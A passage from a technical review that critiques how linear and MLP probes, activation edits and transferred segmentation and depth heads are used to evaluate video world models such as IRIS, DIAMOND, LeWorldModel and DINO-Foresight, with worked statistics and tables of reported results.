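Zhang describes this as a division of labour, in which the tokenizer handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. That is plausible, but these probes can't test it, as Zhang partly acknowledges. The label is the ball's position in a frame the network has just received, so the probe measures perception. A better label for the transformer would be the ball's velocity, because one frame does not show which way the ball is moving. If a probe could recover the direction from the transformer but not from the current frame's tokens, that would show that the transformer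 had combined information across frames.

Zhang doesn't report the denoising step at which the probes were applied to DIAMOND's hidden states, so it is unclear what the probes measure. At every step, the input includes clean recent frames that show roughly where the ball is.

### Baselines far below zero

The raw-pixel probe had an R² of −1.31 on the ball, much worse than always guessing the mean. Zhang takes this failure as evidence that the two networks extract "non-trivial structure", but a score this low means the probe learned a false pattern from its training data. That is a problem with the fit and is little evidence of what the pixels contain.

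The pixels contain the ball's position in a nearly linear form. Between the bricks and the paddle, only the ball moves and the background is plain, so a probe that weighted each pixel there by its column number would give the ball's horizontal position whenever the ball was in that region. Ridge regression has trouble finding this solution because the ball covers so few pixels. A colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and Zhang had 8,000 training frames per fold. If the probe received frames of that size, it could fit its training labels using chance patterns in the bricks. The paddle is much larger, which may be why the same method worked for it.

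The shuffled labels make the overfitting easier to measure. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and an unpenalised probe has p inputs and n training examples. For normally distributed inputs, its expected squared error on new data is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), so

R² ≈ −p/(n − p − 1)

With n = 8,000 and a single IRIS vector of 256 numbers, this gives −0.03. The reported −0.51 corresponds to about 2,700 inputs. Zhang doesn't say how the 16 token vectors of a frame became one probe input. Laying them end to end would give 16 × 256 = 4,096 inputs, and the penalty would reduce the effective number of inputs somewhat.

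The random network's R² is about −1.2 for all four labels, which is what the formula gives for some 4,300 inputs with no information about the label. An untrained network should do better on the paddle and the score, since both are easy to read from the pixels. Anand and colleagues also probed an untrained network, of a different design, on Breakout. Their linear classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. Across the 22 games, the untrained network scored 0.19 on small objects such as balls, against 0.14 for guessing, and 0.58 on scores, clocks and similar displays, against 0.13. Zhang's random network shows no such difference between easy and hard labels, so its poor results probably have a cause other than its lack of training.

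Choosing λ on validation data, separately for each input, could fix all three baselines. With a large enough penalty the predictions approach the mean, so a properly tuned probe rarely scores much below 0. Until someone tunes the baselines this way, the size of IRIS's advantage over pixels or an untrained network is unknown. The existing comparison supports only the claim that, with 8,000 frames and this penalty, the ball's horizontal position is far easier to learn from the hidden states than from the pixels.

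The same problem affects the most striking pattern in DIAMOND. For the ball in Breakout, the linear probe's R² is as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rises to 0.81 at the bottleneck and declines in the later stages. Zhang suggests that the bottleneck concentrates abstract information because fine detail can bypass it through the skip connections. But the bottleneck also gives the probe the fewest inputs. A stage with 64 channels at full resolution provides 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 inputs, and halving the resolution three times reduces this to 4,096. An R² of −1.45 suggests that the early probes had far too many inputs for 8,000 examples.

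At one of the later stages, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP probe 0.91. The ball's position is clearly decodable there, but either it is not linearly accessible or the linear probe overfitted. At the bottleneck, the MLP probe scored only 0.04 higher than the linear probe, so it is accurate to call DIAMOND's representation approximately linear there, but doubtful elsewhere. In Pong, which has no bricks to create chance patterns the probe could fit, a linear probe at the same later stage scored 0.95.

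### Neighbouring frames in different folds

Zhang reports five-fold cross-validation but not how the frames were assigned to folds. If the 10,000 frames are consecutive and were assigned at random, a frame has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of sharing its fold with both immediate neighbours. The other 96% of test frames would have a near-copy in the training set. If each fold was a continuous block of play, only frames at the edges of a block would have one.

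The scores vary little between folds, with a standard deviation of only 0.006 for the ball's horizontal position in IRIS. They would probably vary more if each of the five folds were a separate stretch of play, so this is weak evidence that frames were assigned to folds at random. Anand and colleagues removed exact duplicates between their training and test frames, which helps, but near-copies remain.

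Leakage would inflate the game-score results most, because the score stays constant over many frames and a probe could predict it by identifying the stretch of play. The ball moves between frames, so the label from a neighbouring frame is only roughly right. Leakage is therefore a smaller threat to the ball result than the faulty baselines are, although the MLP probe has more capacity to benefit from it.

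### Why the intervention could hardly fail

To test whether IRIS uses these representations, Zhang edited its hidden states at layer 5 on Breakout. The edit replaced the hidden state h with h + αŵ, where ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the shift. Zhang then compared the model's predicted probabilities for the next token before the edit, pᵢ, with those after it, qᵢ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

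KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Its correlation with |α| was 0.97 for each of the three variables: the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model uses all three.

However, the KL divergence grows with the size of almost any edit, and for small shifts it does so in a fixed way. Treat qᵢ as a function of α that starts at pᵢ when α = 0, and expand the KL divergence around that point:

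1. At α = 0 the two distributions are equal, so the KL divergence is 0.
2. Its first derivative there is −Σ dqᵢ/dα. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0 and this term vanishes.
3. Its second derivative there is Σ (dqᵢ/dα)²/pᵢ − Σ d²qᵢ/dα², and the second sum vanishes for the same reason.
4. By the chain rule, dqᵢ/dα = pᵢ(ŵ · ∇log pᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to h. The remaining sum is therefore ŵᵀFŵ, with F = Σ pᵢ(∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ.

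The matrix F is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the hidden state, and it describes how sensitive the predictions are to a small change in each direction. The result is

KL ≈ ½α² ŵᵀFŵ

The direction of the edit affects only the constant ŵᵀFŵ. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change its correlations, so the correlation between |α| and the KL divergence equals the correlation between |α| and α² for every direction to which the output is sensitive.

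For x spread evenly from 0 to 1, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, the variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. The correlation is

r = (1/12) / √(1/12 × 4/45) = √(15/16) ≈ 0.968

A grid of only 11 values gives 0.963, so by this arithmetic Zhang's figure of 0.97 is what we would expect from an arbitrary direction. A probe direction could affect the predictions a tenth as much as a random one and still produce that figure.

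The sizes of the changes are more informative than the correlations. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. By Pinsker's inequality, an edit moves at most √(KL/2) of the total probability between tokens, which is about 13% for the paddle and 3% for the ball. In a separate experiment, Zhang replaced a frame's 16 tokens one at a time, and the most disruptive replacement gave a KL divergence above 1.0, about 500 times that for the ball.

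The same α can represent different distances on the screen for the ball and the paddle, so the 16-fold difference between them isn't enough to support Zhang's suggestion that the model relies more on the paddle. Shifting h by αŵ changes the probe's estimate by α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's original weight vector. Zhang doesn't report ‖w‖, so a shift of 40 might correspond to one pixel for the ball and twenty for the paddle.

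The token replacements don't establish that the model uses the ball either. The most disruptive token covered the corner with the score and some bricks. It is also the first token of each frame, so its position in the sequence may matter as much as its content. Zhang reports that disruption in Breakout correlated at about 0.56 with distance from the ball, which, taken literally, means that replacing tokens farther from the ball caused more disruption.

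### Two missing controls

One control would repeat the edit with random vectors of the same length. For random unit vectors in 256 dimensions, the average of ŵᵀFŵ is the sum of F's diagonal entries divided by 256. If an edit along the probe direction gives a much larger KL divergence than the random edits do on average, the model's predictions are unusually sensitive to that direction. Random vectors may be a weak baseline, since they can produce hidden states unlike any that the network normally computes. A fairer comparison would also use the difference between the hidden states of two real frames, scaled to the same length.

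High sensitivity would not show that the edit moves the ball, because a larger KL divergence could come from a missing brick or a blurred paddle. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in Othello by comparing the edited model's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. An equivalent test was possible for IRIS because its decoder can turn predicted tokens into a picture. A researcher could choose α so that the probe's estimate moves 10 pixels to the right, generate all 16 tokens of the next frame, decode them and measure where the ball appears. If the model uses the representation, the ball should appear about 10 pixels further right, and the paddle and bricks should not move. A shift of the same size along a random direction should not move the ball.

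Zhang reports neither control. The paper gives no intervention results for DIAMOND, which outputs an image and has no token probabilities to compare. The claim that the simulators use the encoded positions is therefore based on one layer of one network on one game.

Success in the decoded-frame test would be more convincing than failure, which could have other causes. IRIS also receives earlier frames, which would still show the ball on its original path. An edit to the latest frame alone would conflict with them, and the later layers might restore the original position, as happened when Li and colleagues edited a single layer of Othello-GPT. Editing the ball's position consistently across all the frames in the model's memory would reduce that risk.

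## Object positions in world models used for planning

A latent world model predicts the features of future frames without generating the frames. A planner can use these predictions to choose actions, so the planner's success is a practical test of whether the features are useful. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models. On the simplest task, probes recovered the agent's position equally well from two of them, but the planner reached its goal less often with one of the two than with the other.

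### How the planner chooses actions

The planner receives the current frame and a picture of the goal. With the settings that Maes and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Encode the current frame as z₁ and the goal picture as z_g.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of actions. For each one, the predictor computes the next features from z₁ and the first action, then feeds its own output back in with the second action, and so on until it reaches the final features ẑ.
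3. Score each sequence by the squared distance C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, draw 300 new ones that resemble them, and repeat. This search is the cross-entropy method, and it runs for up to 30 rounds on one task and 10 on the others.
5. Carry out the resulting actions, then plan again from the new frame.

The predictor takes five steps of five actions each, so the planner looks 25 actions ahead. The planner compares whole feature vectors and doesn't decode object positions at any step, so an object's position matters only through its effect on C.

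### Three models and three tasks

DINO-WM takes its features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder and trains only the predictor. PLDM and LeWorldModel (LeWM) train the encoder and predictor together on recordings of the task. This creates a risk of collapse, because the encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by mapping every frame to the same vector, which then carries no information about the frame. PLDM prevents collapse with a training objective of seven terms. LeWM uses only two, the prediction error and a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the feature vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. LeWM represents each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers.

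In TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through a door in the wall between two rooms. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block into place. In the cube task, a simulated robot arm moves a cube.

### What the probes recovered

Maes and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes on the encoders' features. Each cell gives the mean squared error and then the correlation r between predicted and true values.

| Quantity | Probe | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
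|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: agent position | Linear | 0.488 / 0.824 | 0.008 / 0.996 | 0.008 / 0.996 |
| | MLP | 0.000 / 0.999 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| Push-T: agent position | Linear | 1.888 / 0.977 | 0.090 / 0.955 | 0.052 / 0.974 |
| | MLP | 0.003 / 0.999 | 0.014 / 0.993 | 0.004 / 0.998 |
| Push-T: block position | Linear | 0.006 / 0.997 | 0.122 / 0.938 | 0.029 / 0.986 |
| | MLP | 0.002 / 0.999 | 0.011 / 0.994 | 0.001 / 0.999 |
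| Push-T: block angle | Linear | 0.050 / 0.979 | 0.446 / 0.745 | 0.187 / 0.902 |
| | MLP | 0.009 / 0.995 | 0.056 / 0.972 | 0.021 / 0.990 |
| Cube: block position | Linear | 0.085 / 0.991 | 0.031 / 0.985 | 0.007 / 0.997 |
| | MLP | 0.007 / 0.998 | 0.003 / 0.999 | 0.002 / 0.999 |
| Cube: gripper | Linear | 0.114 / 0.943 | 0.234 / 0.876 | 0.121 / 0.938 |
| | MLP | 0.038 / 0.982 | 0.066 / 0.967 | 0.048 / 0.976 |
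| Cube: block angle | Linear | 4.223 / 0.176 | 0.996 / 0.061 | 0.996 / 0.062 |
| | MLP | 0.916 / 0.304 | 0.989 / 0.106 | 0.973 / 0.164 |

For PLDM and LeWM, the error is almost exactly 1 − r², which suggests that the labels have a variance of 1. If so, the error equals 1 − R², and always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1. The linear probe on LeWM therefore has an R² of 0.81 for the angle of the T-shaped block and about 0 for the angle of the cube. A cube whose faces are all one colour looks the same after a quarter turn, so the labels may partly explain the low R² for the cube.

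In Push-T, the predictions of DINO-WM's linear probe closely track the agent's true position (r = 0.977), yet their error of 1.888 is much worse than guessing the mean. Correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a wrong scale, so the predictions must have one or both. Least squares would have corrected these on the training data, so the large error probably reflects a problem with the fit and not with DINOv2's features.

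Maes and colleagues report no probes on raw pixels or untrained encoders. A coloured dot on a plain background is easy to locate from the pixels, so the near-perfect TwoRoom scores show that the encoders preserved the dot's position, but not that they learned to find it through prediction.

### Equal probes and unequal planning

On Push-T, LeWM scored better than PLDM on every probe and reached more of its goals (96% versus 78%). On TwoRoom, the two models tied on every probe, but LeWM reached 87% of its goals and PLDM reached 97%, according to figures in *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026). DINO-WM had the worst linear probe score on TwoRoom but reached 100% of its goals.

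Maes and colleagues conclude that the representation is equally informative in both models, so the gap must come from something else, such as the dynamics model (the predictor) or the planning procedure. Elsewhere they suggest that SIGReg causes the gap, because TwoRoom has little variety and forcing its frames to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian may leave the features "less structured". Both explanations can hold if the features contain the position but are arranged so that the distance between them is a poor guide for planning.

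The size of the gap is uncertain because LeWM's success on TwoRoom varies a lot between studies. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained the models and tested each on 500 trajectories. Their model, also called Delta-JEPA, adds a training task in which a decoder predicts the action from the difference between two frames' features. Sub-JEPA is another variant of LeWM. The table gives the probe correlations for the agent's position in TwoRoom and for the fingertip's position in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a target pose.

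| Model | TwoRoom linear | TwoRoom MLP | TwoRoom success | Reacher linear | Reacher MLP | Reacher success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.960 | 0.999 | 93.7% | 0.992 | 1.000 | 64.3% |
| LeWM | 0.950 | 0.999 | 74.9% | 0.869 | 0.969 | 79.9% |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 0.997 | 90.6% | 0.632 | 0.995 | 81.0% |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.777 | 0.972 | 81.3% |

PLDM's linear probe is only 0.01 better than LeWM's here, which is unlikely to explain a 19-point difference in planning success. Sub-JEPA has the lowest probe scores on TwoRoom and still plans much better than LeWM. On Reacher, PLDM plans worst despite having the best probe scores, including those for the arm's joints, which determine whether the arm has reached its target. Zhang and colleagues kept each trajectory's frames together when they split the probe data, so leakage between neighbouring frames can't explain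 the pattern.

### When linear and MLP scores move apart

Gao and Xu's Fast-LeWM predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions directly instead of feeding its own predictions back in. Its linear probe score for the angle of the T-shaped block was 0.828, down from LeWM's 0.902, while its MLP probe score rose from 0.990 to 0.995. Planning success on Push-T stayed at 96%. Delta-JEPA's linear correlation for the Reacher fingertip also fell, from 0.869 to 0.777, while its MLP correlation rose slightly and planning improved by about one point.

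Gao and Xu interpret the change as Fast-LeWM keeping more physical detail in a less linear form. If so, there is no obvious reason for planning to suffer, because the predictor is nonlinear and the planner contains no linear readout. The change may instead be ordinary variation between training runs. LeWM's linear correlation for the block's angle was 0.902 in the original paper and 0.998 in Zhang and colleagues' retrained version, which was trained for five times as many passes through the data. *QQWorld* (2026), another successor that reuses these probes, averages its results over six random seeds, which makes small differences easier to interpret.

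*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a third case, on TwoRoom, but its table contradicts its text. In the table, the linear error falls from 0.0038 to 0.0026 and the MLP score also improves.

More importantly, Zhu and colleagues found that LeWM's features can lack an object's position altogether. In their simplest task, a white ball bounces around on its own and the planner has to steer a red ball to a target without a collision. A linear probe on LeWM's features located the white ball almost perfectly (r = 0.997) but not the red one (r = 0.159), and an MLP probe did no better on the red ball. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials. They then trained the encoder with an extra loss for predicting a transformed version of the objects' bounding boxes. The linear probe's correlation for the red ball rose to 0.997,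 and planning success rose to 92.4%.

A planner can't steer a ball if its features don't encode the ball's position, so a failed probe can be a useful warning. The high probe scores on TwoRoom and Reacher rule out that problem, but they don't show that the planner will succeed.

### When distance misleads the planner

Suppose a feature vector has two entries, the agent's position x and some other feature s, and the goal is at (0, 0). Let C be the squared distance to the goal in this feature space. Plan A ends at (1, 3), so C = 1 + 9 = 10. Plan B ends at (3, 0), so C = 9. The planner chooses B because its C is lower, although B leaves the agent's position three times as far from the goal position. A linear probe would still recover x perfectly.

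Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, describe when such mistakes are impossible. Let c be a plan's true final distance from the goal and d its distance in feature space. Suppose the encoder multiplies true distances by a factor between μ and L, and the predictor's final features are off by at most ε. Then

μc − ε ≤ d ≤ Lc + ε

The planner is certain to prefer plan i to a worse plan j if the highest possible d for i is below the lowest possible d for j, which means

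Lcᵢ + 2ε < μcⱼ

The predictor's error enters through ε, and the arrangement of the features enters through L and μ. No term measures how well a probe can decode the position.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured both parts on TwoRoom, mostly using a reproduction of LeWM. The predictor did well, with an error after 25 actions, the limit of the planner's lookahead, that was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. Feature distance tracked actual distance much less well. It averaged 15.9 for pairs of positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 for pairs 60 to 80 units apart, and 19.9 for pairs more than 150 units apart. These averages imply that L is at least 15.9/20 = 0.80 and μ is at most 19.9/150 = 0.13, so even with a perfect predictor, the guarantee covers only pairs of plans in which one ends at least about six times as far from the goal as the other.

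SIGReg would produce a plateau near 20 for unrelated frames. If each of the 192 entries has a variance of 1, the expected squared distance between two independent vectors is 2 × 192 = 384, and √384 is about 19.6. So beyond a short range, two positions in TwoRoom are about as far apart in feature space as two random draws. This fits Maes and colleagues' suspicion of SIGReg, but Singh leaves the cause open. In two other training runs, which differed in several settings, feature distance kept rising with true distance.

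A ridge probe recovered the object's position with an R² of 0.992 from the reproduction and 0.963 from the weights that Maes and colleagues released. Without retraining the model, Singh added this probe to the planner so that it compared decoded positions instead of whole vectors. For goals 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 26% to 88% with the reproduction and from 14% to 70% with the released weights. This is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the predictor's outputs encode future positions accurately enough to choose actions. It doesn't show that the original planner used the position, because Singh changed the planner to use it.

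Position is not quite the right target either, because straight-line distance ignores the wall. Singh also trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two frames are. The dynamics model can matter too. Planning by this estimate reached 98% of the distant goals with the reproduction but only 34% with the released weights, because their less accurate predictor produced features unlike those the network had trained on.

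These results don't establish why LeWM fell behind PLDM in the original comparison. That comparison used goals 25 steps away, where Singh's reproduction already succeeded 94% of the time and using the decoded positions made no significant difference (92%). Singh also did not test PLDM, and each set of weights came from a single training run. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the learned model with the real simulator so that every forecast is correct, which is one way to isolate the predictor. If LeWM still failed on the 25-step goals with the simulator, the predictor could not be the cause.

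The search also affects the success rate. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) finds that the distance score is informative but unreliable, yet planning often succeeds because the planner can correct its errors. On a maze task, success rose from 77.1% with a single plan to 91.0% with replanning.

The gap between probing and planning appears on Push-T as well as TwoRoom. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of LeWM on Push-T whose probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², while their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. They also scored 64 random plans per trial and compared the model's ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the basic model and about 0.42 and 0.41 for two improved versions, which reached 64% and 93% of their goals. The ranking of random plans therefore doesn't fully explain planning success either. *Supervise What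 Decides Success* (2026) also reports that, with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the readout improved while the success rate fell.

### Why the comparison with DINO-WM is uneven

DINO-WM uses about 200 times as many tokens per frame as LeWM. If each token has 384 numbers, as in the smallest DINOv2 model, a frame has about 76,800 numbers, 400 times as many as LeWM's vector. Maes and colleagues don't say how they combined these tokens into one input for the probe. If they concatenated the tokens, the linear probe would have so many weights that it may overfit. If they averaged them, a dot that fills one patch would contribute only 1/200 of the result. Either problem could explain why the linear probe on TwoRoom reached only 0.824 while the MLP probe reached 0.999.

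The encoders also trained on different data. DINOv2 trained on 142 million varied images and was not adapted to the tasks, whereas LeWM's encoder trained on recordings of the same environment that the probes tested. LeWM's better linear score on TwoRoom may therefore come from training on images of the same red dots and walls. DINOv2's broader training may explain why linear probes predicted the robot gripper's rotation better from its features (correlation 0.828) than from LeWM's (0.124).

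A fair comparison would give every probe the same number of inputs, for example by reducing each model's features to 192 numbers with a projection fitted on the training frames. This projection might discard a small object, so researchers could repeat the test at several sizes. The probes should also use the same training examples, with the penalty tuned separately for each model and whole trajectories held out. To separate the effect of the training method from the effect of training on task data, researchers could adapt DINOv2 to the same recordings and compare it with the frozen version.

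The natural way to compare models for planning is to keep each model's full features and give each planner the same computing time. When Maes and colleagues did this on Push-T and the cube task, LeWM clearly outperformed DINO-WM on both. With no limit on computing time, DINO-WM did better on the cube task, reaching 86% of its goals compared with 74% for LeWM.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2 as its encoder, and only its predictor learned from the task. These probes did not test the predictor, and even a perfectly matched probe on the encoders would not measure DINO-WM's dynamics. Testing the predictor would require training probes on its predicted features and checking whether they give the object's position after the planned actions.

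## Segmentation and depth heads applied to predicted DINO features

Researchers often test a predictor's forecasts with a transferred head, which is a readout trained on the features of real frames and then applied unchanged to forecast features. For segmentation, it works as follows:

1. Run a frozen DINO encoder on labelled frames, and train a head to predict each pixel's class, such as road or car, from the patch features.
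2. Freeze the head.
3. Give the predictor the features of a few observed frames, and have it forecast the features of a later frame.
4. Apply the head to the forecast, and compare the resulting map with the labels for the frame that actually followed.

A depth head works in the same way but outputs a distance for each pixel.

The usual segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels with that class in both the predicted map and the labels, divided by the number with that class in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average IoU over classes as a percentage, so a perfect map scores 100.

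This score needs two reference points. The lower one comes from copying, which means applying the head to the last observed frame's features as if they were the forecast. The upper one comes from applying the head to the true features of the future frame. The recovered fraction places the forecast between them:

recovered fraction = (forecast − copy) / (true − copy)

Suppose the head scores 80 on the true features, 50 on the copy and 71 on the forecast (these numbers are invented). The recovered fraction is (71 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.7. A forecast only as good as copying gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. The formula also works for errors, because both differences change sign. For example, errors of 3.0, 4.0 and 3.4 metres, in the same order, give (3.4 − 4.0)/(3.0 − 4.0) = 0.6.

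### Two models that forecast DINOv2 features

*DINO-Foresight* (Karypidis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving videos with 2,975 training and 500 validation clips. Each clip has 30 frames, and only the 20th has segmentation labels, which cover 19 classes. DINOv2 divides each frame into 2,048 patches. Karypidis and colleagues joined the features from four of its layers, giving 3,072 numbers per patch, and compressed them to 1,152 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The model takes the features of four frames and predicts those of the frame 0.18 seconds after the last. To reach 0.54 seconds, it uses its own predictions as input. The segmentation and depth heads are small networks that combine the four layers, so they have more capacity than a linear probe.

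In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained a more general model, DINO-world, on about 66 million web videos. It forecasts only DINOv2's last layer, which has 768 numbers per patch, and its segmentation and depth heads are linear. They tested forecasts about 0.2 and 0.6 seconds ahead. For segmentation they used Cityscapes and VSPW, which has varied scenes and 124 classes, and for depth they used KITTI, another driving dataset.

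The table gives both models' scores and the recovered fractions calculated from them. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the shorter and longer horizons, in that order.

| Test | True | Copy | Forecast | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-Foresight, Cityscapes, all classes | 77.0 | 54.7 / 40.4 | 71.8 / 59.8 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| DINO-Foresight, Cityscapes, movable objects | 77.4 | 52.0 / 32.3 | 71.7 / 57.6 | 0.78 / 0.56 |
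| DINO-Foresight, Cityscapes, individual objects | 66.2 | 24.7 / 9.5 | 50.5 / 27.3 | 0.62 / 0.31 |
| DINO-Foresight, Cityscapes, depth accuracy | 89.1 | 84.1 / 77.8 | 88.6 / 85.4 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| DINO-world, Cityscapes, all classes | 68.6 | 53.2 / 39.7 | 64.7 / 55.1 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| DINO-world, VSPW, all classes | 52.8 | 47.9 / 42.1 | 51.6 / 47.0 | 0.76 / 0.46 |
| DINO-world, KITTI, depth error | 2.963 | 3.778 / 4.745 | 3.214 / 4.268 | 0.69 / 0.27 |

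Depth accuracy is the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The score for individual objects is average precision, which requires the head to outline each car or person separately.

For segmentation, both models recover about three quarters of the gap between the copy baseline and true features at the shorter horizon, and about half at the longer one. The raw scores can be misleading without the copy baseline. On VSPW, DINO-world scores 47.0, only 5.8 points below the score on true features, but copying already scores 42.1.

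Two other models did worse than copying on VSPW. COSMOS, a video generator with up to 12 billion parameters, scored 46.6 and 40.7 when Baldassarre and colleagues ran DINOv2 on its generated frames. Some of this loss may come from how the frames look rather than from wrong motion. DINO-Foresight, which had trained only on driving, scored 5.9 points lower with predicted features than with true ones at the shorter horizon, whereas copying lowered the score of DINO-world's head by 4.9 points.

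The recovered fraction is unreliable when the true features score only slightly better than the copy. Karypidis and colleagues also forecast the features of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct pixels. Short-term depth accuracy was 61.5 on the true autoencoder features, 60.7 on the copy and 64.1 on the forecast, which gives a recovered fraction of 4.25. Relative depth error was 0.251, 0.252 and 0.281 respectively, which gives a recovered fraction of −29 for the same forecasts.

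### Why the head stays frozen

A probe trained on the predictor's hidden states can adapt to whatever format the predictor uses, but a transferred head cannot, because it was trained only on real features. If the transferred head works, the forecast matches the format of real features and contains the right content, at least in the directions the head uses. A linear head for 19 classes depends on at most 19 of the 768 dimensions, so the forecast could still be wrong in the other 749. Karypidis and colleagues used the same forecast for segmentation, depth and surface orientation, which is a stricter test.

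A low score on predicted features is harder to interpret. Baldassarre and colleagues trained heads on the features of V-JEPA's target encoder and applied them to its predictor's output. On Cityscapes, the score fell from 48.8 to 15.5 at the shorter horizon. V-JEPA's predictor learned to fill in hidden parts of a clip, not to forecast, so its output may lack information about the future scene. The output could also contain that information in a form the head can't decode. Training a new head on the predictor's output could distinguish between these explanations.

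An accurate segmentation or depth map doesn't show how the predictor computed the forecast. It could track each car, or it could shift patches along their recent motion without representing cars. Karypidis and colleagues also trained new heads that received features from inside the predictor along with its forecasts. Segmentation improved modestly, and features from the ninth of 12 layers helped most. These heads are ordinary probes, so the improvement may come from information missing from the forecast or from the heads learning to correct its typical errors. Neither kind of head tests whether the predictor uses the concept that the head decodes.

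Similarity to the true features is not a reliable measure of how useful a forecast is to a head, because small changes to the features can remove much of the information needed to find cars and people. *Latent-Foresight* (Karypidis, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2026) used PCA to compress DINOv2 features to 256 numbers per patch and then restored them. The restored features had a cosine similarity of 0.952 to the originals, but the score for movable objects fell from 66.8 to 37.2. Longer forecasts from the paper's own model had a lower similarity, 0.944, but scored 53.9.

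For the same reason, the upper reference point should use uncompressed features. With the 256-number PCA, the score for all classes fell only 3.3 points from the restored true features to the short-term forecast (51.2 to 47.9). With a model that forecast the full features, it fell 4.1 points (68.1 to 64.0). The PCA version looks like the better forecaster by this measure only because compression had already removed so much information.

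A model that learns its own features can reduce its forecast error even more easily by dropping whatever is hard to predict. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) show this in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, using artificial observations that contain two predictable numbers and 100 random ones. An encoder trained only for predictability kept little besides the two predictable numbers. Its forecast error was about a hundredth that of an encoder trained to reconstruct the whole observation. The discarded numbers were pure noise, but in a street scene the hard-to-predict information might describe a pedestrian.

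### Forecasts that average several futures

If a car might turn left or right, a predictor that outputs one forecast minimizes expected squared error by predicting the average of the possible features. A linear head applied to that average gives the average of the outputs it would give for each possibility.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is equally likely to turn left or right. Where the car would be after a left turn, the head's score for "car" minus its score for "road" is +4 if the car is there and −6 if it isn't. The averaged forecast gives (4 − 6)/2 = −1, so the head labels the place as road. The same happens on the right, so the car disappears from the segmentation map. If the depth at each place is 10 metres with the car and 40 without it, the depth head gives 25 metres at both, which is wrong whichever way the car turns.

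DINO-Foresight and DINO-world each make a single forecast. Both train with a loss that is squared error for small differences and absolute error for large ones, though DINO-Foresight reports nearly the same results with plain squared error. DINO-world's forecasts visibly blur at longer horizons, and its segmentation becomes inaccurate as the horizon approaches one second.

Boduljak and Lan (2025), in *VFMF*, argue that averaging over possible futures makes forecasts less accurate, and propose sampling futures instead. Kerssies, Berton and colleagues (2026), in *A Frame is Worth One Token*, also sample futures, using DINOv3 features. During training, their DeltaWorld model makes 256 predictions from different random inputs and learns only from the one closest to the truth. The table gives DeltaWorld's Cityscapes scores for predictions about 0.6 seconds ahead, and the scores of a version of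 DINO-world that Kerssies and colleagues trained on the same data.

| Forecast | mIoU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of last frame | 39.6 | 0 |
| DINO-world, single forecast | 49.8 | 0.33 |
| DeltaWorld, average of 20 samples | 51.3 | 0.38 |
| DeltaWorld, best of 20 samples | 55.4 | 0.51 |
| True features | 70.5 | 1 |

The best-of-20 score shows that one of the samples came close to what happened, but identifying that sample requires knowing the true future. A model can get a good score even when many of its samples are useless. In an earlier version of DeltaWorld, the best sample scored 46.8, compared with 45.4 for a single-forecast model, but the samples averaged only 31.1. Kerssies and colleagues found that many of them assigned one class to the entire frame.

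Averaging several sampled forecasts can raise their mIoU. On Kubric, a synthetic dataset of moving objects, Karypidis, Gidaris and Komodakis found that a single VFMF sample scored 28.7 for movable objects after eight steps, while an average of 32 samples scored 32.2. A good mIoU therefore doesn't show that a forecast depicts one coherent future.

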